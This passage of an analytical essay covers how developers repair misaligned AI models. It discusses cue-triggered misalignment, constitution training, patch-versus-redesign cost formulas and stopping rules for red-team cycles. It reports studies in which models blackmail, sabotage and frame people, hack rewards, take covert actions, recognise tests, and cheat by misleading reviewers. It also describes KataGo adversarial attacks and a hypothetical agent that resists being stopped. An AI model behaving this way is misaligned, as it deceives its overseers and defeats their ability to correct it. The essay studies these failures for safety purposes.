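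Dubiński and colleagues looked for such cues. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but when they asked how to do it in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 8.7 per cent when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

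They also tested three common remedies on models that had learned to write insecure code: diluting the bad examples with harmless chat, training on harmless chat afterwards, and changing the requests so that users asked for insecure code to teach with. The cue was an instruction to format the answer like code or, for the teaching data, a note that the user was preparing a class. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming.

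| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chat examples | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 |

The remedies helped somewhat, and the rate of misaligned answers after 10,000 harmless examples was low even with the cue. But the diluted model would have passed a standard test, even though it gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when the prompt resembled its training.

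Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues for the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models said their name was Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the question used the same unusual formatting as the 90 examples. The inoculation prompt was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler without the prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" led them to call themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

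These experiments trained models to copy examples, while Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to Anthropic's setting by training GPT-4.1 on obvious lies it had written itself. When they repeated the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the lies. It gave none when the prompts were harmless but similarly worded. This suggests the problem would be smaller in Anthropic's setting, although Dubiński and colleagues didn't test that directly.

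Reviewers therefore need to know what the bad training data looked like before they can check a repair. New versions of an attack won't reveal much if they all lack the cue. Reviewers have to write harmless prompts that share topics, formats or phrases with the data. They can do this only if the developer kept the data and lets them see it.

### Values, rules and reasons

Developers can also try to teach a model what to value. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document in training to generate data and rank responses. According to The Decoder, an earlier constitution was essentially a list of separate principles. The 2026 version devotes much more space to reasons.

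Anthropic generally prefers cultivating a model's values and judgement to giving it strict rules. Rules don't cover every situation, and a model that follows one rigidly can do harm where the rule no longer serves its purpose. Good values and judgement can adapt to new situations. Anthropic grants that clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to spot. Relying on judgement instead makes the model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate.

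Anthropic also argues that training a model to follow a rule can change its behaviour in situations the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the company trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this wouldn't help the person. Claude might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person, and behave that way elsewhere too. This is plausible because training on a narrow behaviour changed the model broadly in the reward-hacking study. Patching a system with an unexplained rule could therefore cause new failures, even if the model always obeys the rule.

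Anthropic keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be so harmful that predictability matters most, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. It calls the absolute rules hard constraints. For example, Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Claude also must not "kill or disempower" humanity. Claude is supposed to keep to these constraints even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires an exception.

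The hard constraints are closer to limitation than to opposition, because they depend on Claude to stay within them. If Claude wanted a forbidden result, it would still have a reason to look for a permitted substitute. Anthropic relies on Claude's values to remove that desire, and the constraints are protection in case those values fail to do so.

The same caution explains why the constitution generally puts "broad safety" above ethics. Broad safety means that Claude shouldn't undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, even when it is confident that doing so would be right. Anthropic reasons that training is far from perfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs, and people need to be able to correct it. The company says this does not require blind obedience. The approach resembles Yudkowsky's advice to aim first for an AI that leaves safety measures alone,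 but here the AI does so because of its values. It therefore still depends on training to instil those values.

### Teaching conduct and teaching reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model reasons for good conduct adds anything to giving it examples. Their main tests put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did these things 22 per cent of the time on average.

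They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with temporary instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in these examples too, but also explained why. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

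A larger set of about 85 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) cut the rate to about 1 per cent. The researchers matched that with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant had no tools and faced no temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered, as the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

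Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, directly on scenarios that resembled the tests. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues think such training tends to fix the symptom and leave the underlying problem. The training also makes the test less useful for finding that problem.

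In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness.

These results come from Anthropic's own models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why the documents work. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. Training on reasons therefore supplements correcting rewards but can't replace it.

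OpenAI had much less success with documents. Its March 2026 report, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the aligned action, another on the same number about AIs that chose the misaligned one, and the third on neither. All three then received ordinary reasoning training but no safety training.

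On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. The differences disappeared when the models had to carry out tasks, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On one set of questions about human well-being, the version trained on stories of misaligned AIs did better than the version trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make alignment more prominent to the model.

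The two companies' results don't strictly conflict. OpenAI used fictional scenarios that contrasted a good choice with a bad one, while Anthropic taught a detailed character and followed it with other training. Either difference might explain why only Anthropic saw the benefit carry over. In June, OpenAI researchers did report broader gains from training with rewards instead of documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks. The improvements persisted when people tried to undo them with adversarial pressure.

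Better training hasn't eliminated such failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other new failures.

### Whether the motive has changed

All of these experiments measure behaviour. Nobody can yet verify what a model wants, so a developer who tries to change its motives may change only how it behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

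OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, encountered this problem in September 2025 while studying scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals. As a proxy, they counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. AiNews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic behaved in ways consistent with scheming in controlled tests. The researchers then used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts, and covert actions fell by a factor of up to 30.

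But models increasingly recognised the tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py". Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, says the rate of such awareness reached 20.6 per cent in an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can lower its measured rate of misbehaviour without changing its motives. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1 per cent of the tasks it recognises as tests and 10 per cent of all others. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, it will act covertly in 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 per cent of all tests. If training raises its recognition to 80 per cent, the rate falls to 2.8 per cent. After release, it would still act covertly in 10 per cent of the tasks it took to be real.

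Apollo checked for this effect by editing models' written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of scheming from 13 to 24 per cent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it by a quarter. If awareness had improved the trained model's results by the same factor, a thirtyfold fall would really have been about sixteenfold, which is still a large improvement. However, the factor could be higher for the trained model, and a model may still recognise a test after researchers delete the sentence in which it mentions being tested.

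Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI's online account of this research gives the example of a model that follows instructions because a monitor might catch it if it didn't. Such reasoning is undesirable whether the model thinks it is in training, in a test or in real use. In Yudkowsky's terms, opposition is keeping the model in line, although its good behaviour could easily be mistaken for successful direction.

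Some models may reason about reward before anyone tries to correct their motives. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that did so explicitly when it was about to enter alignment training. The author doubts that this model was covertly pursuing anything, but thinks that models of its ability could plausibly learn to game their training by that stage. Training such a model against scheming might teach it to satisfy the grader more carefully. This is an argument for shaping a model's values before it learns to think about graders.

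Developers can't measure the problem just by counting how often a model mentions a test. In Apollo's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16 per cent of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the model might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might be "less visible to evaluators". Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Ivanov says in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

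Models can also carry information about tests without putting it into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The best classifier for each model scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness across 37 open models and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was significant, so a developer can't rely on a single score.

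In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), each of a series of models at different stages of training was more likely to suspect a test when told that a monitor was watching. To study suspicion that a model doesn't state, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model on documents about fictional AIs that print a special marker whenever they believe they are in a test. The aim is for the model to do the same, giving researchers a known signal to look for.

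A defender of retraining can reply that motives matter because they affect what a model does, so a real change of motive should show up in situations unlike the training. The advice experiment supports this, because the model was trained on conversations about other people's dilemmas and then behaved better when it had tools and faced a temptation itself. That is hard to explain as memorised conduct. But the scenarios were well-known kinds of alignment test, and the model might have behaved better because it had learned to recognise them.

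Jose and Stastny ran a harder test, which looked at how a model responds to further training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose weaknesses in a test. Afterwards the model seemed to believe this. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related contexts, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks.

After learning to hack, the model became more misaligned than one that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the 0.25 to 0.36 range of the earlier runs without inoculation. If the belief had worked like an inoculation prompt, learning to hack should have done little further harm. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misalignment. When they used the same method to create a new link, between hacking and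 judging actions by their consequences, later training did bring it out.

The experiment covered only one model and one set of tasks, and developers may use far more training to instil values. But the result shows that a model can profess a belief consistently and resist arguments against it, and later training can still bring out something quite different. A retrained model's answers about its values are therefore weak evidence that those values have changed.

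A developer could repeat this test by training a copy of its own model on tasks with known loopholes and measuring how far the misbehaviour spreads. If the copy learned to cheat at coding and then started framing colleagues, good answers about its values would offer little reassurance. If it only cheated at coding, that would be better evidence of a deep change than passing another round of familiar tests, as long as the copy hadn't recognised the measurements as tests too.

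## What redesign costs and when patching is the better choice

A redesign usually costs far more than another patch, and it can also fail. The company with the scheduling agent would have to pay for new training and repeat its review, and it still couldn't verify what objective the new agent had learned. Whether a redesign is worth the money depends largely on how much harm the flaw would do if the agent were deployed with it.

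### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose another patch costs *c* and closes the failure class with probability *q*, while a redesign costs *R* and closes it with probability *s*. If the class is still open when the agent goes into use, the company loses *L*. The expected cost is then *c* + (1 − *q*)*L* for a patch and *R* + (1 − *s*)*L* for a redesign. As long as *s* is greater than *q*, redesign is cheaper when

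*L* > (*R* − *c*) / (*s* − *q*)

Suppose a patch costs 1 and has a 60 per cent chance of working, while a redesign costs 20 and has a 90 per cent chance. The redesign costs 19 more and is 30 percentage points more likely to work, so it has the lower expected cost if the open flaw would cost the company more than 19 / 0.3, or about 63. If the flaw would cost 100, the expected cost is 41 with a patch and 30 with a redesign. If it would cost 40, the patch is better, with an expected cost of 17 compared with 24 for the redesign.

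The work of patching can also add up. If nine in ten repairs open a new flaw, each original flaw takes ten repairs on average. Patching two flaws would then take an average of twenty repairs, as much work as one redesign that removed their shared cause.

Each failed patch is a reason to lower *q*. Suppose the company treats its first estimate of 60 per cent as if it came from five earlier patches, three of which worked. After *n* more failures, its estimate is 3/(5 + *n*). The table shows how the threshold changes, first for a redesign that will probably work and then for one with an even chance of working.

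| Further patches that failed | Estimate of *q* | Threshold for *L* if *s* = 0.9 | Threshold for *L* if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 63 | none |
| 1 | 0.50 | 48 | none |
| 2 | 0.43 | 40 | 266 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 36 | 152 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 32 | 95 |

The first failures change the threshold most. Even if the company becomes certain that no patch will work, it can leave the flaw open and save the cost of patching. Redesign is then worth paying for only if *L* is greater than *R*/*s*, which is about 22 in the third column.

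When *s* is no higher than *q*, there is no threshold, because the redesign costs more and is no more likely to work. The company is in this situation if it doesn't know of a better objective. A very large *L* is then a reason to keep the agent out of use, or to pay for research that might raise *s*. Failed patches may also lower *s* if they show that the developers don't understand what is causing the failures.

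The formula assumes that the company learns whether a patch worked only after release. If tests could show this beforehand, the company could try the patch and redesign only if it failed, at an average cost of *c* + (1 − *q*)(*R* + (1 − *s*)*L*). With *L* at 100 and *s* at 0.9, trying the patch first is cheaper than redesigning at once whenever *q* is above 1/30, or about 3 per cent. A cheap patch is therefore nearly always worth trying if the tests are reliable and cost little. But when an agent can find substitutes for a forbidden action, a clean test soon after the patch is weak evidence that the patch worked.

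### What a fresh start throws away

*Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), an essay on Joel Spolsky's blog Joel on Software, calls Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Almost three years passed between version 4.0 and the first public beta of version 6.0, and Netscape's market share fell sharply during that time.

Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, summarises Spolsky's reasons for not rewriting code from scratch. Old code contains years of debugging and adjustments to strange real-world cases that are recorded only in the code, and a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors can't take the time to replace it. Landley thinks this is mostly good advice and says it is why Linux kernel developers tend to rewrite code by evolving the old version into the new one. BSSw's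 *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, a note for scientific software developers, adds that a team often has to support the old code and its users while it writes the replacement.

An AI developer can avoid some of this loss by recording its findings, so that reviewers can repeat every old attack on the new system. But a new objective also brings new flaws. The scheduling company's old findings wouldn't have revealed that the redesigned agent gained by being switched off early, because the old agent had an incentive to stay on.

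Retraining a model from scratch discards earlier repairs. Those repairs exist only as changes to millions or billions of numbers, which developers can't pick out and copy into a new model. Developers have to repeat the repairs, if they kept the data, and check that each one works again.

Patches are also more likely to work on trained models than on formulas, because a model may generalise from a repair, as Thorstad's snake example suggests. In *GPT-Red* (2026), researchers trained an attacking model against defending models, so the attacker kept adapting as the defenders improved. The defenders also became more robust on tests they hadn't trained on, and more robust than defenders trained against fixed attackers.

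### Repairs by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026, makes a stronger case for patching. The study had AI agents repair ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power-seeking. Each repair was a short period of extra training aimed at one failure. This is closer to a patch than a redesign because it keeps the results of the original training, although it may also change what the model aims for.

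Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, described its next method in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks without showing the agent the test questions. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods trained the model on its own outputs.

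For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method closed. Raising a score from 60 to 80 per cent closes half the gap. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

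For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the failure in almost every test with Petri, a tool that tests for bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The scheduling company should therefore train its agent against several different tests of whether it interferes with a stop, and keep another hidden.

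Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. If that holds elsewhere, patches for failures of this kind will become much cheaper.

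Repairing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 together. They rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten, or that made the model recognise tests or refuse harmless requests more often. After about 60 hours, the best method scored 65 per cent on the alignment audit, using about 2,400 training examples. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version had already had some alignment training, so the 2,400 examples don't account for all of the 65 per cent.

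In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues checked for side effects less strictly. They rejected a method only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions, so a method could pass despite a small loss in these skills or any loss in others. They also didn't test whether the repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because later training brought out misalignment in Jose and Stastny's model even though its stated beliefs had been sound.

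The agents also need a benchmark to train against, so they can't repair a failure that nobody has noticed. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate than the title on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) tested an earlier repair agent on sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, all problems that people already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on research that is harder to check, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then be confident in a repair that had failed.

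### Patching and rebuilding a Go program

The benchmarks in Chen's study didn't adapt to the repaired models. Researchers ran a harder test on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, by training a new attacker against each repaired system. KataGo learns by self-play (playing against copies of itself) and chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", and KataGo is already superhuman at about 64.

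In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers blocked this with a few lines of hand-written code and kept training the attacker, which then found a much more serious weakness.

In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones, which KataGo seemed to evaluate as almost impossible to capture, and then slowly surrounded the ring. This "cyclic attack" won 96 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72 per cent when it used 10 million. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned the attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the original paper on the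 attacks, reports that the attacking program is otherwise a poor player and loses even to amateurs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions that occur in the cyclic attack. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against.

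The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network was the cause. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks might misjudge large rings. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players.

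They then trained fresh attackers against all three defences. The 27 per cent figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defence | Fresh attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
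| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic attack from a final round of attacker training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
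| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences fairly, because the attackers had different amounts of training. But every defence had a weakness that an attacker could exploit, usually with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. All the attacks except the gift attack were forms of the cyclic attack. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing.

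The defences did increase the resources an attack needs, which may be enough if attackers have few. KataGo's developer had little reason to do more, since *L* is tiny when the only harm is a lost game of Go. A flaw this persistent would be a much stronger reason for redesign in a system that people rely on for their safety.

In the comments on a forum post about *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained why the repairs didn't carry over from one ring to another. Rings differ in size, in how firmly their stones connect, in whether the stones inside can survive, and in many other ways, so there are an enormous number of combinations. These combinations are rare in self-play, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't transfer to them well enough. Each new attacker finds one or two of the remaining gaps and has no incentive to find more.

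This counts against the idea that trained models generalise from repairs. KataGo was trained on many examples of a pattern that amateurs learn easily, and still didn't learn the general rule. The repairs in Chen's study generalised better, but they were checked with fixed tests and audits, while KataGo played opponents trained to beat that particular version. When the company estimates *q*, it therefore has to consider who will be looking for gaps. A patch may be much more likely to hold up against ordinary users than against an optimiser, and the scheduling agent itself could be an optimiser.

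KataGo also shows that repeated findings don't prove the reward is wrong. Winning at Go has an exact definition, and KataGo's reward matches it. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because an opponent that evaluates positions the same way may never exploit KataGo's blind spots. Rewriting the reward would therefore not help, but changing how KataGo trains might help a lot.

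For the same reason, the transformer doesn't count as a failed redesign. The researchers used something like a redesign's worth of computing, 563 days of graphics-processor time, to train a new network from scratch. But they kept both the reward and self-play, so they didn't change the part they now suspect. The experiment ruled out convolutional networks as the cause, but it leaves open whether a different training process would work. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have produced strong programs for the board game Stratego.

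The Go experiments also show that checking a patch can take far more computing power than making it. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. If the scheduling company's checks also cost 18 times as much as its patches, a patch and its check cost 19, and a redesign with the same check costs 38. With *L* at 100 and *s* at 0.9, trying another patch first is worthwhile only while *q* is above 19/48, or about 40 per cent. By the earlier estimates, *q* falls below that after the third failed patch, even if the checks catch every failure.

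On 29 July 2026, KataGo's training site announced the first official release to support transformers, and on 25 August the project began switching self-play to that architecture. The announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but don't mention cyclic attacks. Since KataGo still trains by self-play, the 2024 result is a reason to expect that the weakness remains, although Tseng and colleagues allowed that a much deeper transformer might remove it.

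The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July match with a two-stone head start. He concentrated on territory in the deciding game, so that win didn't test the cyclic attack.

### When a team is better off not finding flaws

The cost comparison treats the company as a single decision-maker. But the team that builds the agent may have to pay for a redesign from its own budget, while most of the harm from a flaw falls on customers or other departments. If the team bears only a tenth of the loss, its threshold for redesign rises from about 63 to 633.

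The team may even be better off not knowing about a flaw. Suppose a flaw would cause a loss of 100 in use, and the company requires a redesign whenever somebody finds a flaw of that kind. If nobody finds it, the team bears 10 of that loss. If somebody finds it, the team pays 20 for the redesign and bears an expected loss of 1 from the chance that the redesign fails. Finding the flaw therefore leaves the team 11 worse off, although it saves 70 overall.

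A team in this position has a reason to search less, or to report the agent's copying and its calendar trick as two minor bugs. If the company requires a redesign after three findings in the same class, the team can avoid it by putting each finding in its own class. People can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because it is easy to believe a finding is minor when the alternative is missing a deadline.

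The agents in Chen's study also had an incentive to overstate their success. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. The researchers didn't report any methods from these attempts. But the count leaves out any cheating they missed, and they say the agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

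Some of the study's safeguards would also help against under-reporting. A separate evaluator scored the models, the agents couldn't see the hidden tests, and they had to describe each method before they knew its result. The scheduling company could likewise have people outside the team run the search and classify the findings, using a definition of "minor" that they wrote down beforehand. (Who should have the final say is a matter for the stopping rule.)

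The company could also pay for redesigns from a central fund. In the example, the team would then bear an expected loss of 1 if somebody found the flaw and 10 if nobody did, so it would gain by looking for the flaw. But a team that doesn't pay for redesigns may ask for too many. Requiring a short investigation of the cause before any redesign would limit this, and would also reduce what the team loses by reporting a finding.

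Paying reviewers for each finding would encourage them to split one flaw into several. The company could instead measure how well they search by planting known flaws in a test copy of the agent. If they find only three out of ten, a short list of real findings is weak evidence that the agent is sound. The planted flaws need to be about as hard to find as real ones, because easier ones would make the reviewers look better than they are. To discourage the team from playing down findings, outsiders could rate again a random sample of those the team called minor, and review the whole list if they often disagreed with the team.

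## Stopping rules for red-team cycles

A team that wants to avoid a redesign can nearly always argue for one more patch. The company with the scheduling agent can limit this by adopting stopping rules, which are conditions set in advance for ending the red-team cycle. It needs one rule for accepting the agent and another for sending it back for redesign.

### Accepting a system and giving up on a design

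An acceptance rule ends testing when the system is good enough for a stated use. For example, the company might require the agent to pass 59 new tests in a row. An agent that would fail at least 5 per cent of such tests has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 59. A redesign rule ends patching when the findings have made it too unlikely that the objective is right.

An agent can fail acceptance tests without needing a redesign. For example, it may put too many meetings in the wrong time zone even though its objective is sound. An agent with a wrong objective may also pass every test if nobody tried the case that would have exposed it, such as stopping the agent at noon.

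If the company has only an acceptance rule, it has no way to conclude that the design has failed. Each bad round leads to another patch and another round, until one happens to find nothing. Suppose an unsound design averages 4 findings a round and the patches never reach the cause. The chance that any given round is clean is e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one clean round in 20 is 31 per cent. If the reviewers run out of ideas and average only 2 findings a round, the chance of at least one clean round in 20 rises to 95 per cent. After a clean round, the agent goes into use with the same objective and a good test report.

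OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model unless it adds mitigations that reduce the risk enough. This rule is one-sided because it sets no limit on how many times OpenAI may add mitigations and try again.

### The parts of a redesign rule

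The scheduling company should count each failure class at most once a round, so that ten versions of the calendar trick don't count as ten reasons to redesign. But a wrong objective may cause all its failures through one incentive, which would put every finding in the same class, so the company also needs a rule for recurring classes. In the earlier cost example, another patch was no longer worthwhile after the third failure, so the rule could require a redesign once a class has survived three patches.

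Every round should use the same effort, such as four reviewers working for five days with the same tools and the same number of queries. Otherwise the team can lower the count of findings by shortening the round.

Some findings are serious enough that a single one should stop the cycle and halt the agent immediately. The company has to list these findings before testing starts, when it also defines a minor finding. The list might include an agent copying itself to an outside server, turning off its monitoring or hiding an action from the administrator. Such a finding doesn't always show that the objective is flawed, since a programmer's mistake could also turn off the monitoring, so somebody still has to investigate the cause before ordering a redesign.

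The company also needs tests that the team never uses for repairs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how easily the same failures can end up being used for both. When OpenAI's employees tried a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to repair a model, but the new tests aren't an independent check on it. The scheduling company should have outsiders write a separate set of tests and tell the team only whether the agent passed. Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the tests, so the outsiders would have to replace them from time to time.

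A more capable agent may find plans that the old one couldn't, so the rule should list the changes that reopen the review, such as a new model, longer tasks, access to more systems, or more copies working together. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A review of one agent would be weak evidence about a group that size. OpenAI's governance framework partly allows for such changes. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold.

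Someone outside the team should decide whether the agent goes back for redesign. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This separates the advice from the team, but the leaders who decide also have a business to run. The scheduling company could give this decision to one person who isn't responsible for the agent's budget or launch date. That person could refuse a redesign only by giving written reasons, which the reviewers could challenge. If no decision came within a week, the redesign would go ahead.

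Finally, the rule has to specify the next step, or the team may respond to the trigger by adding another restriction. The company could require the team to take the agent out of use, stop patching and investigate the cause. If the cause is an ordinary bug, the team fixes it and the cycle continues. Otherwise, the team has to change the part of the objective or training that produced the behaviour, and the new agent faces all the old attacks as well as new ones.

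### Setting the number with a sequential test

The company still has to decide how many failure classes are too many. It can use a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which doesn't require choosing the number of rounds beforehand. The test keeps a running score and ends when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. Here the score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the earlier probability example.

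Suppose again that the reviewers average 1 finding a round on sound designs and 4 on unsound ones, counting each failure class as one finding. Each finding adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score, and each round subtracts 3, the difference between the two averages. After *n* rounds with *k* findings in total, the score is

*S* = *k* ln 4 − 3*n*

The limits depend on how often the company is willing to be wrong. If it accepts sending back 5 per cent of sound designs and passing 5 per cent of unsound ones, the upper limit is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and the lower limit is about −2.94.

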